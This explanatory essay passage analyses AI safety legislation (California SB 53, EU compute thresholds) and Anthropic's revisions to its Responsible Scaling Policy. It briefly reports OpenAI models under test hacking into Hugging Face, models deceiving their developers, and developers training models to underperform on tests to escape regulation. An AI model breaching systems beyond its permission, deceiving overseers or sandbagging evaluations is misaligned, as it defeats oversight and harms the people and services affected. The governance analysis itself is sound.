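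The rival explanation is that companies got the law they were willing to accept. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces successive versions of the bill. The July text required a "safety and security protocol" that described the company's testing "in specific detail". By September this had become a "frontier AI framework" describing how the company "approaches" the subjects it covers. Legislators had also narrowed whistleblower protection from employees in general to those who work on safety risks.

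In the September version, they also removed the July version's requirement for a yearly outside audit from 2030. The working group's advice can't explain that, because its report had favoured independent evaluation. CSIS attributes the removal of audits in both California and New York to industry opposition, which seems a likelier reason than a shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins does expect few firms to have both the technical skill and the independence that Illinois requires, but California would have had more than four years to find some.

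Company lobbying is only part of the explanation. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but still has to obey it. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law also includes duties that were not in the Seoul commitments, such as reporting incidents to a state agency and protecting whistleblowers.

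Industry did not have a single position either. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were working on the main state bills, and CSIS notes that the company explicitly meant to influence them. A company that already bears the cost of a framework has a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear it too. The Daily Herald reports that Anthropic was among those whose concerns led to amendments in Illinois. Legislators there clarified the auditors' qualifications, protected confidential information and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, but they kept the audit. By then Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own, had alarmed even the White House, which opposed state AI laws. Lobbying had limited what California passed in 2025, but Illinois was able to go further a year later.

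It is harder to know what legislators would have done if no company had published a framework. Anthropic's policy predates all of these bills, including SB 1047, so there is no bill from before the practice began to compare them with. CSIS describes the laws and company policies as evolving together, because the same small group of people worked on many of them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group and contributed to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic.

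Concern about catastrophic risk, and advocates who wanted a law, would probably have produced some bill even without the companies' frameworks. But the frameworks gave legislators a ready-made duty that the largest developers could hardly call unworkable, since they had publicly said they were already meeting it. Schimmelfennig's account of entrapment fits this well. It also explains why companies could much more easily resist annual audits, which they had not promised to accept.

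### What a company can still change

The state laws require a company to have a framework and follow it, but set no minimum standard for its safeguards. Each law allows the company to change the framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer in the earlier example could use this before the release to delete the promise about outside biologists, or to raise the exam score that triggers the tests. It would then have followed its framework as amended. The 30 days might even let it change the text, release the model and publish the change afterwards. In its release report, the developer would have to summarise the assessments and state how far outsiders were involved, so an attentive reader might notice the missing tests. The attorney general might argue that an amendment doesn't count until it is published.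 No court has ruled on the point.

Companies still face some deterrent to weakening a framework, because they have to do it in public and give a reason. The fine for ignoring one may matter less. For the smallest company that counts as large in California, the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the comparable maximum in Europe is at least 3 per cent. Much also depends on how closely officials read the documents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be, and expect its early decisions to shape how the state manages these risks for years.

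SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap, because it did not cover the Hugging Face breach by models that OpenAI was testing (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other covers models that deceive their own developer, but excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. Wiener told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Europe's reporting duty has a similar problem. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI) suggests that doubt about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

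A company can also decide which of its promises become legally binding. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go further than the law or differ from it. California therefore probably cannot enforce the voluntary policy, even though that policy started this development.

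SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish and comply with a framework that covers the ten subjects, and Anthropic has chosen a document other than its voluntary scaling policy to do that. If the duty applies only to the chosen document, Anthropic can rewrite the scaling policy, as it did in February 2026, without having to give the state a justification. An attorney general could try to argue that the duty covers the scaling policy too, since it fits SB 53's definition of a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but, as with consumer law, that would not stop Anthropic from openly dropping a promise.

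## The compute thresholds written into AI law

The three state laws on safety frameworks measure the size of a model by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The states' threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European Union's is 10^25. Officials chose the two numbers within six weeks of each other in late 2023, when a handful of models had passed 10^25 and no known model had passed 10^26. The American officials intended the 10^26 threshold to be temporary.

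### Why lawmakers count operations

These laws are aimed at models that could do serious harm, and they use compute as an indirect measure of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains why legislators have preferred this to testing models' abilities directly. Evaluators can test a model only after a developer has paid to build it. They have no standard method, so two teams may reach different answers, and neither can easily prove that a model lacks a given ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test so that the law wouldn't cover it.

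Training compute avoids most of these problems. Developers estimate it before they start, because they have to book the chips. Regulators can check it afterwards, since cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and anyone can convert chip-hours into operations. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

The link between compute and danger comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Particular abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but that is often the right way to score. With a self-driving car, for example, what matters is how often it crashes. An operation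 count can therefore suggest that a model deserves a closer look, but it can't show what the problem might be. The article recommends using a compute threshold only as a filter and giving somebody the power to update it.

### How a stopgap reached the statute book

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models, including the results of red-teaming. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models counted and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". "Until such technical conditions are defined", the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

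The higher threshold was roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so for general-purpose models the fallback placed almost no burden on companies when it took effect. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the fallback lapsed before any secretary had replaced it.

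By then California's legislators had already used the threshold. SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced about three months after the order, applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase that appears in the order. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Wiener used the phrase again in SB 53. New York and Illinois then modelled their laws on California's, and a draft federal bill in the House adopted the number in 2026. The Biden administration also reused the number in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Trump administration abandoned that May.

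Two drafters working separately might both have picked 10^26, but they are very unlikely to have written the same eleven words around it. The shared wording is much stronger evidence of copying than the overlap between the White House commitments and the G7 code. The legislators probably copied it because companies already knew the number, and a state law that matched the federal rule would spare them a second definition.

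SB 1047 would also have let a state agency change the threshold, as the order let the Secretary of Commerce do. SB 53 has no such provision. The order is no longer in effect, but the threshold will stay in American law until three state legislatures remove it or Congress overrides them.

### What Europe's number presumes

The EU's threshold was more contested. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the member states added one later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The deal that negotiators reached in early December kept some binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the heaviest for those with "systemic risk", which it identified by a threshold of 10^25 operations.

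That number was low enough to cover GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the leading models of 2023. Europe's threshold therefore applied to the market leaders from the start, while the American one applied to hardly anyone. The European threshold was also high enough to exempt most European developers at the time, which probably made it easier for the three governments to accept.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law does not automatically treat such a model as dangerous. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can include arguments against the presumption.

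Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, but poor data and outdated methods leave it well behind the leading models on every test. The company could submit those results and argue that its model does not belong in the top group. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a company that stopped complying while it waited would be taking a risk. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, allows an exemption only "exceptionally" and for "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, which suggests that few companies will get one.

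The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. SB 53 allows neither kind of exception. It classifies any model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier model", regardless of how well the model performs, and excludes all others, even if they may be dangerous.

### What it costs to cross the line

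Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), converted the thresholds into money. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed that a developer rents Nvidia's H100 chips, then the company's latest, and trains with numbers stored in eight bits. The calculation for 10^26 has five steps:

1. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second. A well-run training job achieves about 40 per cent of that, or 8 × 10^14.
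2. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 34.7 million chip-hours.
4. At $2 per chip-hour, these cost $69.4 million.
5. Training runs rarely go perfectly, so Clark adds half again for bugs and hardware faults, which brings the total to about $104 million.

For 10^25 operations, every figure is a tenth as large, and the total is about $10.4 million. Clark also estimated the cost using the older A100 chip, which needs about 150 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At 80 cents per chip-hour, that costs $119 million, even before the allowance for faults.

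Newer chips lower the cost. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, performs about 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, reaching 10^26 operations takes 15.4 million chip-hours. Rental prices depend on the size and length of the contract. At $3 per chip-hour the run costs $46 million, or $69 million with Clark's allowance for faults. At $4, twice what Clark assumed for the H100, it costs $62 million, or $93 million with the allowance. Reaching 10^25 costs between $7 million and $9 million with the allowance.

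These are minimum figures because they cover only chip rental for one training run. Clark's method gives about $21 million for GPT-4, but OpenAI's chief executive has said the model cost "much more" than $100 million. For Gemini Ultra, which took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the method gives $52 million, while researchers have estimated $70 million to $290 million. Staff, failed experiments and less efficient chips probably explain most of the difference.

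Falling prices would have changed who SB 1047 covered. The bill applied only if the training compute also cost more than $100 million, which was close to what 10^26 operations cost in 2024. On newer chips, the same run would have cost less than $100 million and no longer been covered. SB 53 has no cost condition. More developers will cross its threshold as compute gets cheaper, but those with revenue below $500 million still won't have to publish a framework.

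### How many models will cross it

Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it expected when it drafted the law. A year later, Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to quantify this in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecasting that 165 models would pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 of those would pass 10^26.

They started from the total computing power used for AI worldwide and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

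Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of training compute. The largest model's share has varied widely, so they let it range from roughly 5 to 50 per cent of the year's total. Finally, they ran a simulation 1,000 times, each time drawing models at random in each size range until the compute for that range was used up.

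For 2028, the middle 90 per cent of the simulations gave between 103 and 306 models above 10^25, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning report that their method also reproduces the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and two with more than 10^26. The median forecast based on its database is 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. These figures are probably underestimates, since the database includes only notable models and may miss some smaller ones.

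The number of models the EU regulates could still be smaller. Some developers never offer their models in Europe, and it is unclear whether the law treats image and video generators as general-purpose. But a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it, though the Commission sets a high threshold for the compute used in the modification, at one-third of the compute used to train the original.

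Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a moving threshold would cover. If a law covered every new model whose training compute was within a factor of ten of the largest model yet trained, their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

### The case for a fixed number and the case against

If the threshold moved with the largest training run so far, a company might not know whether the law covered its next model, because rivals often keep the size of their runs secret. With a fixed threshold, a company needs to know only its own plans, so it can hire evaluators and tighten security before training begins. A court can also settle a dispute by counting operations.

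The main objection is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that rate has held since the executive order, there have been slightly more than four doublings, a gain of about 17-fold. Matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 would then take about 6 × 10^24 operations today, which is below even the European threshold.

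Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. The article reports that many such techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. A developer can let a model use more compute on each answer, which training thresholds don't count. Or it can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called *distillation*, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations.

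Careful definitions can deal with part of this. The EU counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore above California's threshold, even though its initial training alone falls below it. Distillation is harder to deal with because the EU rule counts the operations that generate the synthetic data, but probably not those used to train the large model that generates it.

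Some dangerous models fall far below all of these thresholds. Researchers once changed MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, so that it looked for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. The executive order tried to catch specialised models of this kind by setting a lower threshold for biological data, but the state laws did not copy it.

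How much these gaps matter depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. If developers only have to publish a plan, covering a few harmless models does little damage, but missing a dangerous one is worse. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which makes that less likely in Europe if its staff notice the dangerous ones.

### Who can change the numbers

The three sets of rules allow very different people to change the number:

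| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Who can change it | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | Legislature and governor, by passing a new law |
| When they must consider it | "As needed on a regular basis" | When necessary, with no fixed date | State officials make yearly recommendations from January 2027 |

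The Commission would make its change through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt without reopening the law. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, it could raise or lower the threshold or add others. In principle, this is far easier than passing a bill in Sacramento.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on plans to update the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher number to lighten the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission's work plan listed the update as "tentatively scheduled for 2026", according to press coverage reported in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed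 to an update, despite requests from experts and governments, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed many of its rules, but kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes these requests as less simple than their title suggests. The 10^25 presumption appears to have still been in place at that point.

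One reason for the delay may be that there are arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. The law defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models. Those models keep getting larger, so a threshold meant to single them out should rise. But better algorithms will let smaller models acquire dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so a threshold meant to catch a particular ability should fall. The Commission has to decide which purpose the threshold serves before it can choose a number.

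Raising or lowering the threshold would also upset somebody. Raising it would please France and Germany, but it would have looked odd in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and a senior German member of the European Parliament had criticised the Commission's enforcement. Lowering it would bring in more European companies when fears about competitiveness have already slowed the law's implementation, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Keeping the old number requires no decision, and nobody in particular gets the blame for it.

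Companies that have built their compliance around the 10^25 threshold may not welcome a change either. Those well above it gain nothing from a higher threshold that exempts their smaller rivals. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how rules can be adaptable and still legally predictable. The longer the threshold stays in place, the more people will have planned around it.

The Commission can also handle awkward cases through rebuttals and designations. These relieve the pressure to change the threshold, but they require officials to examine models one at a time. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, and their workload would grow substantially if the number of models rises as forecast.

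A deadline might help get the thresholds reviewed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a study that found American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. The EU's law sets no such interval. California's threshold is harder to change, but its timetable is firmer. Its Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the definition of a frontier model, the first by 1 January 2027.

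## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and other promises withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop building more capable models whenever it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. By then other companies had imitated the policy, California and New York had passed laws requiring large developers to write similar ones, and the European Union's code of practice included a similar request. Anthropic's own policy was voluntary, so its board could change it.

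### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, with stronger barriers to misuse and better protection for its weights. In a review of the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

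These were if-then commitments, and applying them strictly meant pausing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the key sentence, in which Anthropic pledged to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level.

Anthropic's pledge always allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, notes that version 2 of the policy broadened this exception in October 2024. After that, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The other developer's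 actions still had to pose a serious risk to the world, but the developer no longer had to be malicious, nor the catastrophe imminent. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2 extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and none removed the pledge to pause. But both 2025 changes relaxed requirements that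 were about to apply.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and reversed the default:

| Version | What Anthropic does by default | When it may or must do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pauses if it lacks the required safeguards | May loosen them in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pauses if it lacks the required safeguards | May lower them if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent protection |
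| 3.0 (February 2026) | Proceeds if it judges that the benefits justify the risks | Must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if its closest rivals all have strong safety measures |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires a delay only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and only under two conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until it matches them. Neither condition applies when some competitors with such a model can make the argument and others cannot.

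Anthropic also removed the requirement to reach ASL-4 security, which would protect model weights against theft by hostile states. It now recommends that standard to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit" to following it alone. It no longer has to produce a formal argument that it has controlled the risks once a model can do the work of a junior researcher. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

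Anthropic kept all its existing ASL-3 safeguards as a minimum, whatever its rivals do. It also kept an executive in charge of the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures.

The main additions were Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic explicitly does not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, must approve it.

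### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argued that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that rivals might not pause, and that no developer could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The prospect of a pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's main example of ambiguity about risk is biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But the tests don't establish that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to appear before such a study ends.

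Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed that testing was falling behind. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The ambiguity is a better reason to rewrite the thresholds than to drop the pause. Anthropic had been applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, and could have continued.

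Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, instead thinks that it was extremely hard to specify sensible thresholds years in advance, and that it was better to discover this through a company policy than through a statute. The compute thresholds support this argument from option value, since Anthropic could rewrite its thresholds whenever it liked, while California lawmakers would need to pass another act to change theirs.

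The argument about rivals is the most important. Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the most careful developer stops, the least careful set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do useful research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but think a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted others to act. They fear that companies which copied Anthropic's policy will now weaken their own without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always point to a worse competitor to justify what it wants to do. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the escape clause already covered that situation.

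Williams and Freund have a good answer to the last point. If Anthropic had kept the pledge to pause and relied on the clause, it would have had to argue each time that it was adding little risk, even when that was untrue. Abandoning the promise openly was more honest. But the argument still assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. Nobody can test that assumption, and Anthropic makes money if people believe it.

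Anthropic's evidence that some safeguards are beyond any single company is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that "SL5", security against the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. But the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was roughly RAND's SL4, one level lower. SL4 may still be too expensive for a company whose rivals don't adopt it, but RAND's finding about SL5 does not show that.

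A company that must halt its business when it crosses a threshold has an incentive to hide bad news, and will look for reasons to think it hasn't crossed. But the same threat also makes its staff work harder, and Mowshowitz doubts that a list of goals will push Anthropic as hard as the prospect of having to stop. Anthropic's own review partly supports him. In it, the company credits the old policy with forcing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. Some of the incentive to hide bad news also remains under the new policy, because the remaining duties to delay depend on Anthropic's own judgement that a model is "highly capable".

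Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not adopt them. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz summarises Karnofsky's view as being that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely.

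This defence is fair about the text of the policy, but less so about how Anthropic's staff described it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. When another critic complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear". Thomas thinks critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but he also says that he and many colleagues presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

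### What the reversal cost

Anthropic needed only its board's approval to change the policy, after consulting the Trust. According to Thomas, staff had been discussing something like version 3 since January 2025. The reversal carried little legal risk because Anthropic announced it openly and had put its legal duties in a separate document.

The damage was mostly to Anthropic's reputation. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time* both reported that the company was retreating from its safety promises. Some people who worry about AI risk wrote that they would no longer take its statements at face value. Habryka objected when Thomas called a duty in the new policy something that Anthropic was "committed" to, and Mowshowitz thought "intending" was the right word. The loss of trust matters most if Anthropic later needs people to believe a promise, for instance in a mutual slowdown with competitors.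 Any commercial cost is hard to see. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that they were trading about 19 per cent above the offer price at the end of November.

People had already acted on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that Anthropic used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepts that it played some role in recruitment, but disputes that it weakened regulation. Anthropic got a good deal of credit for the promise and withdrew it fairly easily, because nothing else the company needed depended on keeping it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could not get out of its 1975 human-rights promise, which had earned it little credit.

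The promise had some lasting effects, at least where compliance was not too burdensome. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that screen users' messages and Claude's answers for dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, found the burden reasonable and has kept them since. Some other companies have built similar filters for content about biological weapons. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have paused if compliance had become too burdensome, because it rewrote the policy first.

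### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could pause even when no rule required it, and version 3.2 let the Trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 reduced the group entitled to see completely unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

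Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company-wide doubling in the pace of progress meets this threshold if automation plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Progress here means improvement in the models' abilities, not in researchers' productivity. For example, if a developer's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined effect is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. A year at double the pace would contain two years of such growth, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

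Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has already observed. It disclosed on 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace.

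METR had already suspected that Anthropic was close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that it was plausible the company had exceeded that. METR calculated from figures in the private report that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic might well have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the models of that date posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

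METR's broader study estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

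Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to five things:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, including research on its internal workings;
- an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try;
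- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert body.

None of these requires a pause, and Anthropic had started on several of them before November. It had launched the security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the completion of the internal testing goal to 6 October. Version 2.2, by contrast, would have required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could double the pace of progress, and Anthropic would have had to pause until it achieved that or could invoke the escape clause.

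The remaining duties to delay probably don't apply either. Anthropic has not named any model as "highly capable", and because OpenAI and Google are close behind, it could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one.

The declaration is some evidence for Anthropic's argument about incentives, since the company admitted crossing a threshold once doing so no longer required it to stop. But it had other reasons to be candid, because it made the admission in a registration statement, where it is liable even for honest mistakes, and METR had published its findings five days earlier. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

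Anthropic has since voluntarily slowed down slightly. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law limiting how quickly companies may use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

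Williams and Freund complained in the spring that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation, given its own argument that only collective action would work. That criticism is weaker now because, besides the November proposal, Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But Anthropic has not written the waiting period into its policy. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current, so the company could drop the wait without amending the policy.

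### Withdrawals at Google and OpenAI

Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer than Anthropic's pledge to pause. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company published a set of AI principles with a list of things it would not build, including weapons, and surveillance tools that violate international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025 and, like Anthropic, blamed competition for a change it had the power to make alone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. The pledge had calmed a revolt inside the company, and by 2025 the people it was meant to satisfy had much less influence.

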